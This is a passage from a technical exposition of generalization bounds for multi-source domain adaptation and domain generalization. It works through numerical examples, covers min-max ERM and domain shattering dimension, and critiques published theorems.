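Two cut-offs disagree on the interval between them. The interval from 0 to ½ contains all of the first source's inputs and half of the target's. No interval has a larger difference in probability, so the divergence is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$. By symmetry, it is also 1 for the second source. Any weighted average of the two divergences is therefore 1, so Theorem 4 gives no useful guarantee. But an equal mixture of the sources is the target distribution, so the divergence in Theorem 5 is 0.

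With 5,000 labelled examples from each source and 95% confidence, $\Omega$ is about 0.197, so the upper bound on target error is 19.7% in Theorem 5 and 119.7% in Theorem 4. But giving the first source 80% of the weight raises the divergence in Theorem 5 to 0.6, because the mixture then produces an input below ½ with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5.

### Where does the number of sources appear?

If every example counts equally, then $\alpha_j = \beta_j$ and

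$$\sum_{j=1}^k \frac{\alpha_j^2}{\beta_j} = \sum_{j=1}^k \beta_j = 1.$$

The number of sources drops out of $\Omega$, leaving only the total $m$. The table gives $\Omega$ for cut-off rules ($d = 1$) at 95% confidence.

| Sources $k$ | $\Omega$ with 10,000 examples in total | $\Omega$ with 1,000 examples per source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.560 |
| 10 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 100 | 0.197 | 0.068 |

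This is consistent with the hospital example, in which a million records from one hospital gave no information about how hospitals vary. Theorems 4 and 5 concern one target and treat the sources as fixed, so the divergence and joint error terms account for differences between domains. The number of sources is a sample size only when the domains are drawn at random.

Adding a source can still change the bounds. If it adds new examples, $\Omega$ shrinks, as in the last column of the table. Splitting the same number of examples among more sources does not shrink $\Omega$.

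Adding a source lowers the average divergence in Theorem 4 only if the new source is closer to the target than the existing ones are on average. Suppose we add a third source, uniform between 2 and 3, to the two half-interval sources. Its divergence from the target is 2, so with equal weights the average rises from 1 to 1.33.

A new source can improve the bound in Theorem 5 if some mixture that includes it matches the target better than the old mixtures. With the best weights, adding a source cannot raise the divergence, because the learner can give the new source zero weight. With equal weights, however, the distant third source raises the divergence from 0 to 0.67. A learner with unlabelled target inputs can look for weights that bring the mixture close to the target, but uneven weights increase $\Omega$, and $\lambda_\alpha$, which also depends on the weights, remains unknown.

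An experiment by Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, comes close to holding the amount of data fixed. They trained image classifiers on collections of photographs and tested them on another collection, Caltech-101. Training on LabelMe and SUN, which have 5,938 images in total, gave 84.7% accuracy under ordinary ERM. Replacing SUN with VOC2007 raised accuracy to 98.8%, although the total rose only to 6,032 images. Training on all three gave 97.9%, so adding SUN to the better pair did not help. Across all four target collections, training on three sources beat training on two of them in eight of twelve comparisons.

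### Bounding by the worst source

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Learning*, avoided choosing weights by using the largest source error and the largest divergence:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \max_j \varepsilon_j(h) + \tfrac12 \max_j d_{H\Delta H}(D_j, D_T) + \lambda_{\max},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the smallest value of $\varepsilon_T(h) + \max_j \varepsilon_j(h)$ in $H$.

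With $n$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled examples from each domain, the sampling terms depend on $k$ only through a logarithm. For cut-off rules with $n = 10{,}000$ and 95% confidence, these terms add up to 0.097 for one source and 0.107 for 100 sources, each with its own 10,000 examples. If 100 sources instead share 10,000 examples, the terms add up to 0.895, because the learner has to estimate each source's error and divergence from only 100 examples.

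For a given hypothesis, this bound is never tighter than the 2010 bound applied to any one of the sources, since each maximum is at least as large as the corresponding value for that source. Adding a source therefore never lowers the bound. In practice, it serves as a training objective that a learner can minimize without knowing which source is best.

To use the bound for training, Zhao and colleagues extended the domain-adversarial network to several sources, with one domain classifier for each source-target pair. A "hard" version updates the network at each training step using only the source with the worst combination of label-prediction error and distinguishability from the target. A smoothed version uses every source but gives the worst ones more weight. They tested both versions on images of digits, with 20,000 labelled images from each of three sources. The table gives accuracy on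 the target.

| Target | Best single source, no adaptation | Three sources pooled, no adaptation | Smoothed multi-source network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.4% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
| Handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds | 51.9% | 56.1% | 68.7% |
| House numbers | 81.4% | 77.1% | 81.6% |

Pooling tripled the training data but reduced accuracy on two of the three targets. The comparison somewhat favours the single source, because Zhao and colleagues chose that source by its accuracy on the target test set, which a learner could not do in practice.

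Zhao and colleagues also counted vehicles in traffic-camera images, adding source cameras one at a time. For one target camera, the smoothed network's average error fell from 1.71 vehicles per frame with two sources to 1.19 with five, then rose to 1.30 with seven. For another, it fell from 2.34 with two sources to 1.46 with six, then rose to 1.51 with seven. They attribute the rise to the dependence on the worst source, but the worst-source bound does not explain why the first few additions helped. They also added the cameras in order of increasing estimated divergence from the target, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of using more cameras from the effect of using less similar ones.

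### Unseen targets near the sources

In domain generalization, the learner has no target inputs for choosing weights or measuring divergence. Albuquerque and colleagues therefore assumed that the target lies in or near the convex hull of the sources, which is the set of all their mixtures. They proved that if the largest divergence between any two sources is $\eta$, the divergence between any two mixtures is at most $\eta$, because the difference between two mixtures is a weighted average of differences between pairs of sources.

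Let $\pi_j$ be the weights of the mixture closest to the target, and $\gamma$ the divergence between that mixture and the target. If all domains share a labelling rule, their bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \sum_{j=1}^k \pi_j\,\varepsilon_j(h) + \gamma + \eta.$$

When the labelling rules differ, the bound has another term for the difference. Albuquerque and colleagues argue that the bound supports collecting diverse sources, since a larger hull is more likely to contain the target or come close to it ($\gamma$ near 0). The bound also suggests training a representation that makes the sources hard to tell apart, which reduces $\eta$.

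For a target inside the hull, $\eta$ is unnecessary. Error is an average over inputs, so if the target is a mixture of the sources and shares their labelling rule, then

$$\varepsilon_T(h) = \sum_{j=1}^k \pi_j\,\varepsilon_j(h) \le \max_j \varepsilon_j(h).$$

In the half-interval example, the sources do not overlap, so $\eta = 2$ and the bound is vacuous, even though the target error is exactly the average of the two source errors. The inequality on the right holds even when the weights are unknown. It supports min-max ERM, which chooses the hypothesis with the lowest worst-case error over the training domains.

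For a target outside the hull, the bound can fail unless $H$ contains the labelling rules. Its proof starts from the upper bound that target B contradicted, and target B contradicts this one too. Applying the 2010 bound to the nearest mixture gives a correct version without $\eta$, but with half of $\gamma$ and a joint error:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \sum_{j=1}^k \pi_j\,\varepsilon_j(h) + \tfrac12\gamma + \lambda_\pi.$$

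The divergence between sources does matter if the learner has to fix the weights before seeing the target. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, proved a version that holds for any fixed weights $\alpha_j$:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \sum_{j=1}^k \alpha_j\bigl(\varepsilon_j(h) + \lambda_j\bigr) + \tfrac12\gamma + \tfrac12\eta.$$

They also showed that $\gamma$ can be the distance to any distribution whose divergence from every source is at most $\eta$, not only to a mixture of the sources. For example, if the sources are uniform between 0 and 2 and between 2 and 4, this larger set includes the uniform distribution between 1 and 3, which is not a mixture of them. For a target with that distribution, the two divergence terms add up to 1.5 with mixtures alone and to 1 with the larger set. The bound is vacuous in both cases.

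This is a problem for training that aligns the sources, because as $\eta$ falls, the set of distributions within $\eta$ of every source can shrink, leaving the target further outside it. Sicilia and colleagues therefore added a step that keeps the sources diverse during training.

Albuquerque and colleagues tested alignment with one domain classifier per source, each trained to distinguish that source from all the others. On a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, their method averaged 73.6% accuracy on the held-out style, compared with 71.6% for ERM. These figures are optimistic because the version of each model was chosen by its test accuracy on the held-out style. When they used only source data to decide when to stop training, their method's average fell to between 65.6% and 68.8%. In a comparison on brain recordings, which also used only source data for this choice,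 the method recognized the emotional state of unseen people with 55.8% accuracy, compared with 52.0% for ERM.

With labels from several sources, a learner can also detect some bad alignments. *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example like the earlier sliding one, except that both domains are sources. Because the learner has labels for both, it would find an average training error of 50% and could reject the representation.

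Zhang and colleagues also propose a bound without a joint error. It reweights each source's errors by the ratio of target to source density and adds the difference between the labelling rules on target inputs:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \sum_{j=1}^k \alpha_j \left(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_j}\!\left[\frac{p_T(x)}{p_j(x)}\,|h(x) - f_j(x)|\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_T}|f_j(x) - f_T(x)|\right).$$

This requires every source with positive weight to cover the whole target. In the half-interval example, a hypothesis that is correct below ½ and incorrect above it has no error on the first source. If all the weight is on that source, the right-hand side is 0, but the target error is 50%.

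*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) continues the work on the hull by extending the comparison of mixtures to joint distributions of inputs and labels, so that it also covers changes in label proportions.

### Combining classifiers for an unknown mixture

The bounds above are for a single hypothesis trained on data from all the sources. Sometimes, for example because of privacy rules, the learner receives only a classifier from each source, not the data. *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) studies this problem for targets that are mixtures of the sources. It assumes that the learner knows each source's input distribution $D_j$ and has a hypothesis $h_j$ with error at most $e$ on $D_j$.

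Averaging the hypotheses with fixed weights can fail badly. Suppose one user receives only spam and has a filter that blocks everything, while another receives only wanted mail and has a filter that blocks nothing. Each filter makes no errors on its own user's mail. But a fixed weighted average of the two gives every message the same score, so its average error on an equal mixture of the users' mail is 50%.

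The solution is to let the weights depend on the input. For source weights $z_j$ that add up to 1, the distribution-weighted rule is

$$h_z(x) = \sum_{j=1}^k \frac{z_j D_j(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^k z_i D_i(x)}\,h_j(x).$$

For each message, this rule relies most on the filters of the users most likely to receive it. In the example, the rule makes no mistakes as long as the two users never receive the same message.

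If the learner knows the target's mixture weights, it can use them as $z$. For a convex loss, the loss of $h_z$ on the target is then at most the weighted average of the source losses, and so at most $e$. If all sources share a labelling rule, there is also a single $z$ for which the loss is at most $e$ plus an arbitrarily small amount on every mixture.

The main step, as Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018) explain in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, is to smooth the rule slightly and show that, for some $z$, the loss on every source is at most the $z$-weighted average loss plus a small amount. The argument for known weights bounds that average by about $e$, so the loss is at most about $e$ on each source and hence on every mixture.

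For other targets, *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012, first presented in 2009) bounds the loss using a family of divergences based on density ratios. In the simplest case, if the target density is nowhere more than $R$ times the density of some mixture of the sources, the loss is at most about $Re$, where $e$ is the error on every source. With $e = 2\%$ and $R = 2$, the bound is about 4%. But if the target produces inputs that no source does, as in the 100-cell example, $R$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

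The 2008 result proved that a good $z$ exists but gave no way to find it. Hoffman and colleagues supplied the first algorithm, which repeatedly solves a convex approximation to the problem of equalizing the losses across sources. The algorithm is certain to reach a local solution, but not necessarily the best one. A simple test shows whether the solution is the best, and in their experiments it was. They also extended the guarantee to sources with different labelling rules, for classifiers that output probabilities. In practice, the learner must estimate the source distributions, and the guarantee weakens as those estimates become less accurate.

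## How does the bound on average error shrink as random training domains are added?

The bounds in the previous section treat the sources and the target as fixed, so the learner has to measure or assume how far apart they are. The learner can instead assume that the training domains and the new domain all come from one random process. Suppose a company picks 100 users at random, trains a spam filter on their mail and gives the filter to another randomly picked user. The mail from the 100 users already shows how much inboxes vary, so the company does not need to measure the distance between them.

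### Drawing domains at random

The random process is a meta-distribution $Q$, a probability distribution over domains. The training domains $D_1, \dots, D_k$ are independent draws from $Q$, each with $n$ labelled examples, and the new domain is one more draw. The learner wants a low average error over new domains:

$$\varepsilon_Q(h) = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim Q}\,[\varepsilon_D(h)].$$

The bound on average error doesn't include the joint error λ, even if the labelling rule varies between domains. If 1% of users want exactly the mail that others report as spam, a filter that is perfect for everyone else has an average error of 1%. We can estimate roughly how common such people are from a large random sample of users, but not whether the next user is one of them, so a bound on $\varepsilon_Q$ doesn't guarantee low error for that user.

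Baxter (2011) used this two-stage sampling for related tasks, such as recognizing the faces of different people, in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, which dates from 2000. His learner uses the training tasks to choose a hypothesis class from a family of classes, then uses labelled examples of the new task to pick a rule from that class. If every class contains only one rule, the second step is unnecessary and his measure of error becomes $\varepsilon_Q$.

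Blanchard, Lee and Scott applied the idea to domain generalization in 2011, for new domains that have no labels. The main example in the extended version, *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017), is a blood test that records several properties of each cell in a sample. A pathologist must separate one type of cell from the rest by hand before making a diagnosis. Each patient's cells follow a slightly different distribution, so each patient is a domain, and the laboratory's archive of hand-sorted samples provides the training domains.

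### Two levels of sampling error

The learner observes the average training error $\hat\varepsilon(h) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_j \hat\varepsilon_j(h)$, where $\hat\varepsilon_j(h)$ is the fraction of mistakes on domain $j$'s sample. Adding and subtracting the true errors on the training domains splits the gap in two:

$$\varepsilon_Q(h) - \hat\varepsilon(h) = \underbrace{\varepsilon_Q(h) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^k \varepsilon_{D_j}(h)}_{\text{domain level}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^k \bigl(\varepsilon_{D_j}(h) - \hat\varepsilon_j(h)\bigr)}_{\text{example level}}.$$

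The domain-level part does not depend on the examples at all. For a fixed $h$, the errors $\varepsilon_{D_1}(h), \dots, \varepsilon_{D_k}(h)$ are independent numbers between 0 and 1 with expected value $\varepsilon_Q(h)$. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies as it did to emails, with domains as the independent draws. For a finite class, the union bound extends it to every $h$ in $H$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the domain-level part is at most

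$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2k}}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses, $\delta = 0.05$, and the learner knows every hypothesis's exact error on every training domain, as if $n$ were infinite. The numerator is then $6.91 + 3.69 = 10.60$.

| Training domains $k$ | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 |

The bound is vacuous with three training domains, the number used in the benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where one style is always held out. Halving the gap requires four times as many domains, and a gap of 0.1 requires 530. Baxter's theorem has the same dependence on $k$ but much larger constants, because it also covers infinite families of classes. For these 1,000 hypotheses, it requires about 307,000 domains to reach a gap of 0.1.

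For the example-level part, the $kn$ examples are independent once the $k$ domains are fixed. Hoeffding's inequality does not require them to have the same distribution, so the same formula holds with $kn$ in place of $k$. With 100 domains, 100 examples from each and $\delta$ split equally between the two parts, the domain level contributes 0.238 and the example level 0.024. Increasing the number of examples per domain to 10,000 reduces the example-level contribution to 0.002 but leaves the domain-level contribution unchanged.

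These are worst-case limits. For one fixed hypothesis, the variance of the average training error has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\hat\varepsilon(h)\bigr) = \frac{V}{k} + \frac{W}{kn}.$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the hypothesis's error across domains, and $W$ is the average of $\varepsilon_D(h)\,(1 - \varepsilon_D(h))$. For the classifier with 5% error at half of all hospitals and 35% at the rest, $V = 0.0225$ and $W = 0.1375$. With 100 hospitals, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points with one record per hospital, 1.9 with ten and 1.55 with a hundred. With unlimited records it is still 1.5. If the classifier had the same error everywhere, $V$ would be zero and only the total number of records would matter.

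The analysis so far gives each domain equal weight, which pooled training does only if the domains supply equal amounts of data. Suppose that one of 100 hospitals supplies half the records and the other 99 share the rest equally. The sum of the squared weights then replaces $1/k$ in Hoeffding's inequality. That sum is about 0.25, so the pooled sample has the same domain-level bound as four equally weighted hospitals. Averaging the hospitals' error rates instead of pooling their records gives the bound for 100 equally weighted hospitals.

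### When the classifier also sees the new domain's inputs

The method of Blanchard and colleagues needs no target data during training, but its classifier takes as input both a cell and the whole unlabelled sample from the same patient, so its boundary can differ between patients. With unlimited data, the method gives the best possible classifier for almost every patient if the input distribution determines the labelling rule. Targets A and B violate this condition because they have identical inputs and opposite labels.

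The bound for this method also has a domain-level part of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. Its example-level part behaves differently. For a Gaussian-like measure of similarity between samples, it is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Adding domains does not reduce this term, because the classifier has to infer each patient's distribution from that patient's $n$ cells alone. The term grows slightly, because the inference has to succeed for all $k$ patients at once. Going from 100 to 10,000 patients at 95% confidence makes the domain-level term ten times smaller and this term 27% larger.

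### From 1,000 hypotheses to infinite classes

For infinite classes, Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, define a version of Rademacher complexity for domains:

$$R_Q(H) = \mathbb{E}_{D_1, \dots, D_k}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_{h \in H} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^k \sigma_j\,\varepsilon_{D_j}(h).$$

It is large if, for most random splits of the training domains into two groups, some hypothesis does badly on one group and well on the other. Let $R_{kn}(H)$ be the ordinary Rademacher complexity of the hypotheses' mistakes on the $kn$ examples. Then

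$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sup_{h \in H}\bigl(\varepsilon_Q(h) - \hat\varepsilon(h)\bigr)\Bigr] \le 2\,\mathbb{E}[R_{kn}(H)] + 2R_Q(H).$$

The second term comes from comparing the $k$ training domains with another $k$ domains drawn from $Q$. The average error on the new domains has expected value $\varepsilon_Q(h)$, so the domain-level gap is at most the expected worst difference between the two sets. Both sets are drawn the same way, so swapping the $j$-th domain of one with the $j$-th of the other does not change this expectation. Deciding each swap by a coin toss introduces the random signs $\sigma_j$, and bounding the two sets separately gives $2R_Q(H)$. The first term comes from the same argument applied to examples.

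The three-step argument for ERM in the introduction then bounds its expected excess error, the amount by which its average error on new domains exceeds the lowest in $H$, by the same two terms. For typical classes, they are of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{kn}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The first fraction never exceeds the second, so the sum always lies between $1/\sqrt{k}$ and $2/\sqrt{k}$.

Gouk and colleagues conclude that a learner should use a simpler class, or regularize more heavily, when it has to work on new domains. The finite-class formula shows why. With 100 domains and 95% confidence, going from ten hypotheses to a million raises the domain-level bound from 0.17 to 0.30, so the larger class is worthwhile only if it lowers the training error by about 12 points. If the 100 domains supply 10,000 examples in total and only error on those same domains matters, the bound rises from 0.017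 to 0.030, and the larger class has to lower the training error by about one point.

### The missing domain-level confidence term

The Rademacher bound above limits an expected value. Gouk and colleagues also give a version that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, in which the learner can compute the complexities from its sample. Its confidence term, the allowance for an unlucky draw of the data, is

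$$5\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2kn}}.$$

This term vanishes as $n$ grows, even if $k$ stays fixed. That cannot be right, because taking more examples from each domain does not make an unrepresentative sample of domains more representative.

A class with a single hypothesis gives a counterexample. Suppose the hypothesis is always right on half of all domains and always wrong on the rest, so that $\varepsilon_Q = 0.5$. With only one hypothesis, the random signs average out, so both Rademacher terms are zero on average, and the theorem's sample versions are exactly zero. With 100 domains, 10,000 examples from each and $\delta = 0.05$, the confidence term is 0.007. The bound therefore fails whenever the hypothesis is wrong on 49 or fewer of the 100 training domains. This happens 46% of the time, but the theorem allows a failure rate of at most 5%.

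The proof limits the expected size of the domain-level gap but omits the allowance for how far the gap can stray from that expectation. Replacing one training domain can change the average error by $1/k$, however many examples the domain has, so the allowance has to be of order $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/k}$. The first version of the same paper includes it. In that version, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, have separate confidence terms for the two levels:

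$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2kn}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2k}},$$

with total probability of failure $2\delta$. In the counterexample, at 95% confidence, these add up to 0.45, which is loose but valid. The error does not affect the bounds on expected values, including the one for ERM.

### Can a specialised method beat ERM?

Gouk and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the excess error that any learner must have on the hardest problem. The bound comes from two extreme cases that a learner for random domains has to handle. If $Q$ always produces the same domain, the problem is ordinary learning from $kn$ examples. If every domain consists of a single labelled input, its $n$ examples are copies of one another, and the problem is ordinary learning from $k$ examples.

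Let $\bar R_N$ be the largest Rademacher complexity of $H$ on any $N$ inputs, with labels written as $+1$ and $-1$. The theorem bounds the worst-case excess error of every learner from below by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\bar R_{2kn} + \bar R_{2k}\bigr) - \tfrac{1}{4}\bigl(\bar R_{kn} + \bar R_k\bigr).$$

If $\bar R_N = c/\sqrt{N}$, this is about $0.10\,c\,(1/\sqrt{kn} + 1/\sqrt{k})$, which shrinks at the same rate as the upper bound for ERM. Gouk and colleagues conclude that no method can substantially outperform ERM across all problems in which the domains share a labelling rule. They suggest that this explains why specialised methods had failed to beat ERM reliably on benchmarks.

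The theorem supports a weaker conclusion. The proof omits a factor of ½ when it rewrites classification error, and restoring it reduces the lower bound's constant from 0.10 to 0.05. The corresponding upper bound for ERM has a constant of 1, about 20 times larger. These two bounds do not rule out a method with a constant 20 times smaller, which would reach the same error with 1/400 as many domains because error falls as $1/\sqrt{k}$. The lower bound also concerns the hardest problem, where each domain is a single input and gives no information about the others. A method designed for a narrower kind of shift could still do better on that kind.

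Two other papers reach similar conclusions about rates. Wang, Wu and Zhang prove a lower bound on the number of training domains a learner needs, and attribute the poor results of specialised methods to too few training domains. *Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (ICML 2026) proves that minimising the average training error is, under some conditions, optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

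Assumptions about the domains can help more than a new training objective. Gouk and colleagues analyse two. The first is that each hypothesis's error differs by at most $s$ between any two domains, so the domain-level part is at most $s$ even with one training domain. If $s = 0.05$, a single domain gives the same guarantee as about 2,100 random domains in the 1,000-hypothesis example. One way to meet this condition is to build $H$ from rules that ignore the differences between domains, such as image classifiers unaffected by rotation. Every rule in $H$ must meet the condition, so the learner cannot use the training data to pick out the rules that do.

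The second assumption is that no input is more than $\rho$ times as likely in one domain as in another, and that all domains share a labelling rule. A hypothesis's error on a new domain is then at most $\rho$ times its error on any training domain, and the bound on ERM's excess error has no $1/\sqrt{k}$ term:

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_Q(\hat h)] - \min_{h \in H} \varepsilon_Q(h) \le 2\rho\,\mathbb{E}[R_{kn}(H)] + (\rho - 1)\,\mathbb{E}[\hat\varepsilon(\hat h)].$$

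If the training error is zero, plenty of data from one domain is enough. The assumption is strong, though. The classifier with 5% error at some hospitals and 35% at others requires $\rho$ to be at least 7, and a scanner whose images no other scanner could produce would make $\rho$ infinite.

In both settings, Gouk and colleagues again prove lower bounds that match ERM's rate, so the improvement comes from the assumption, not the choice of method.

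A hypothesis can also have low average error but high error on some domains. Dwork and colleagues compare a hypothesis with 30% error on every domain to one with 0% error on half the domains and 50% on the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25%.

### A bound that uses curvature

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, argue that earlier bounds treat domains as ordinary data points. Domains are probability distributions, and some are closer together than others. The new bound uses this geometry to refine the domain-level confidence term. The paper quotes the $kn$ term from Gouk and colleagues accurately, and criticizes earlier theory for failing to separate the two levels. The first version of Gouk and colleagues' paper had already separated them, so the new element is the use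 of geometry.

An encoder maps each input to a point in a representation space, so each domain becomes a distribution over that space. Let $\nu$ be the average of these distributions over $Q$. Two numbers then enter the bound:

- $C$ measures how far any domain departs from the average. It is the largest value, over the domains considered, of $\int (p_D/\nu)^2\,d\nu$, where $p_D/\nu$ is the density of the domain relative to the average. If all domains are identical, $C = 1$. If ten equally common domains never produce the same representation, $C = 10$.
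- $K$ is a lower bound on the Ricci curvature of the space together with $\nu$. On an ordinary sphere of radius $r$, with $\nu$ spread evenly, $K = 1/r^2$.

Wang and colleagues call $1/\sqrt{C-1}$ the invariance of the representation. With probability at least $1 - 3\delta$, and with a constant $q$ that limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction, they bound the gap for every $h$ in $H$ by

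$$2\hat R_{D_1, \dots, D_k} + \frac{2q}{k}\sum_{j=1}^k \hat R_n^{(j)} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\right) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(C-1)\ln(2/\delta)}{k\,K}}\right).$$

The first term is a Rademacher complexity computed from the errors on the $k$ training domains, and $\hat R_n^{(j)}$ is the complexity of $H$ on domain $j$'s examples.

The last term comes from asking how much the worst domain-level gap can change when one training domain is replaced. The usual answer is $1/k$, because an error lies between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues bound the change by the Wasserstein distance between the old and new domains, divided by $k$. A theorem from geometry states that a distribution whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from $\nu$ is $I$ lies within $\sqrt{2I/K}$ of $\nu$. Since $I$ is at most $C - 1$, going from one domain to the other by way of $\nu$ gives a change of at most

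$$\frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\frac{2(C-1)}{K}}.$$

This is smaller than $1/k$ only if $K > 8(C-1)$. The last term equals the domain-level confidence term of Li and colleagues when $K = 8(C-1)$, and is larger when $K$ is below that value. Quadrupling that curvature would halve it.

For the ten domains that never overlap, $K$ must exceed 72, which on an ordinary sphere means a radius below 0.118. No two points on such a sphere are more than 0.37 apart, so the Wasserstein distance between any two domains is at most 0.37. At $K = 72$, where the curvature argument only just matches $1/k$, the sphere's size alone already gives a bound of $0.37/k$.

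The assumptions also limit the benefit of a large $K$. The proof requires the loss to change by at most one unit per unit of distance in the representation, so the loss cannot have a hard cut-off. Shrinking every distance tenfold multiplies $K$ by 100 but makes this requirement ten times stricter, so rescaling a representation does not by itself improve generalization. The curvature must be positive, and $C$ must be finite. All domains must also share a labelling rule on the representation, which is a stronger condition than sharing one on the raw inputs. The domains in the earlier sliding example lose their shared rule when encoded.

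The first and last terms depend on the number of domains $k$, and both still shrink as $1/\sqrt{k}$ for typical classes. Curvature changes only the constant in the last term. The two middle terms depend on $n$ and do not shrink as domains are added, because the proof bounds the sampling gap in each domain separately and then averages these bounds. With 100 examples per domain and 95% confidence overall, the third term is 0.46 for any $k$. Li and colleagues bound the average over all domains at once, so the corresponding term in their result shrinks as $kn$ grows.

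## How many domains are needed to do well on nearly every new one?

A classifier that makes no errors on three quarters of domains and gets every input wrong on the rest has an average error of 0.25. A classifier with 25% error on every domain has the same average. Bounds on average error do not distinguish between them, but the first would be useless at one hospital in four. In their 2025 paper, Dwork and colleagues therefore set a different goal. They fix a threshold $\tau$, the largest acceptable error on a single domain, and look for a hypothesis that exceeds it on at most a small fraction $\gamma$ of new domains:

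$$\Pr_{D \sim Q}[\varepsilon_D(h) > \tau] \le \gamma.$$

A bound on average error controls $\gamma$ only weakly. By Markov's inequality, the fraction of domains with error above $\tau$ is at most the average error divided by $\tau$. For $\tau = 0.3$, an average of 0.25 allows almost 83% of domains to exceed the threshold, and guaranteeing $\gamma = 0.01$ requires an average of at most 0.003. A hypothesis with 20% error on every domain never exceeds the threshold, but its average guarantees only that it stays within the threshold on at least a third of domains.

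### Training for the worst domain

Dwork and colleagues assume that some hypothesis in $H$ has error somewhat below $\tau$ on every domain that $Q$ can produce. This hypothesis need not be the best one for any particular domain, and the domains can otherwise differ in any way.

Even then, ordinary ERM can select the wrong hypothesis, and adding training domains can make this more likely. With $\tau = 0.3$, the earlier hypothesis with 30% error everywhere is always acceptable, while the one with 0% error on half the domains and 50% on the rest fails on half of new ones. ERM selects the second whenever it fails on fewer than 60% of the training domains, which happens 62% of the time with ten random training domains and 97% of the time with 100.

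Min-max ERM instead minimizes the worst error over the training domains:

$$\hat h = \arg\min_{h \in H}\ \max_{1 \le j \le k}\ \hat\varepsilon_j(h).$$

A single training domain on which the second hypothesis fails is enough to rule it out. With ten training domains, the probability that the sample contains no such domain is 1 in 1,024.

### Counting domains for 1,000 hypotheses

Suppose that $H$ is finite and that the learner knows every hypothesis's exact error on every training domain. A hypothesis *passes* on a domain if its error there is at most $\tau$. By assumption, some hypothesis passes on every domain, so min-max ERM returns one that passes on all $k$ training domains. However, that hypothesis may have passed by chance and could fail on new domains.

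If a hypothesis fails on more than a fraction $\gamma$ of domains, the probability that it passes on $k$ random ones is at most $(1-\gamma)^k$, which is at most $e^{-\gamma k}$. By the union bound, the probability that any such hypothesis in $H$ passes on all of them is at most $|H|e^{-\gamma k}$. This is no more than $\delta$ when

$$k \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma}.$$

For 1,000 hypotheses and $\delta = 0.05$, the numerator is 9.90, so 100 training domains are enough for $\gamma = 0.1$ and 991 for $\gamma = 0.01$. A million hypotheses would raise the number for $\gamma = 0.1$ only to 169.

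Many benchmarks still have far fewer domains than this. Even when a single classifier is fixed in advance and passes on three random domains, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it passes on at least 37% of new ones.

### Why the rate is 1/*k*

The bound on $\gamma$ shrinks as $1/k$, whereas the gap in average error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$. The bound on $\gamma$ shrinks faster because one failure is enough to eliminate a hypothesis, so the learner does not have to estimate how often it fails. A hypothesis that fails on a fraction $\gamma$ of domains will usually fail at least once within a few multiples of $1/\gamma$ draws.

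If every hypothesis fails on some training domains, the learner has to estimate a failure rate, and random variation in the sample matters more. The table compares the two cases for 1,000 hypotheses at 95% confidence, using the Chernoff bound, which is sharper than Hoeffding's inequality for rare events. Each entry is the most by which the failure rate on new domains can exceed the rate on the training domains.

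| Training domains $k$ | Hypothesis passes on all of them | Hypothesis fails on 10% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.094 | 0.181 |
| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.047 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.014 |

Each tenfold increase in $k$ divides the first column by about ten and the second by less than four. So the faster rate depends on assuming that some hypothesis in $H$ passes on every domain, not on using a threshold instead of an average.

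### The domain shattering dimension

A union bound can't use $|H|$ when the class is infinite, so the proof has to count something else. VC-dimension arguments count the ways hypotheses can label inputs, while Dwork and colleagues count the ways hypotheses can succeed and fail on domains.

The domain shattering dimension $d_{\text{dom}}$ depends on the threshold $\tau$ and a margin $\alpha > 0$. An error below $\tau - \alpha$ is low, an error above $\tau$ is high, and anything in between is neither. $H$ shatters a set of domains if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some hypothesis has low error on every domain in the first group and high error on every domain in the second. The dimension $d_{\text{dom}}$ is the size of the largest set that $H$ shatters.

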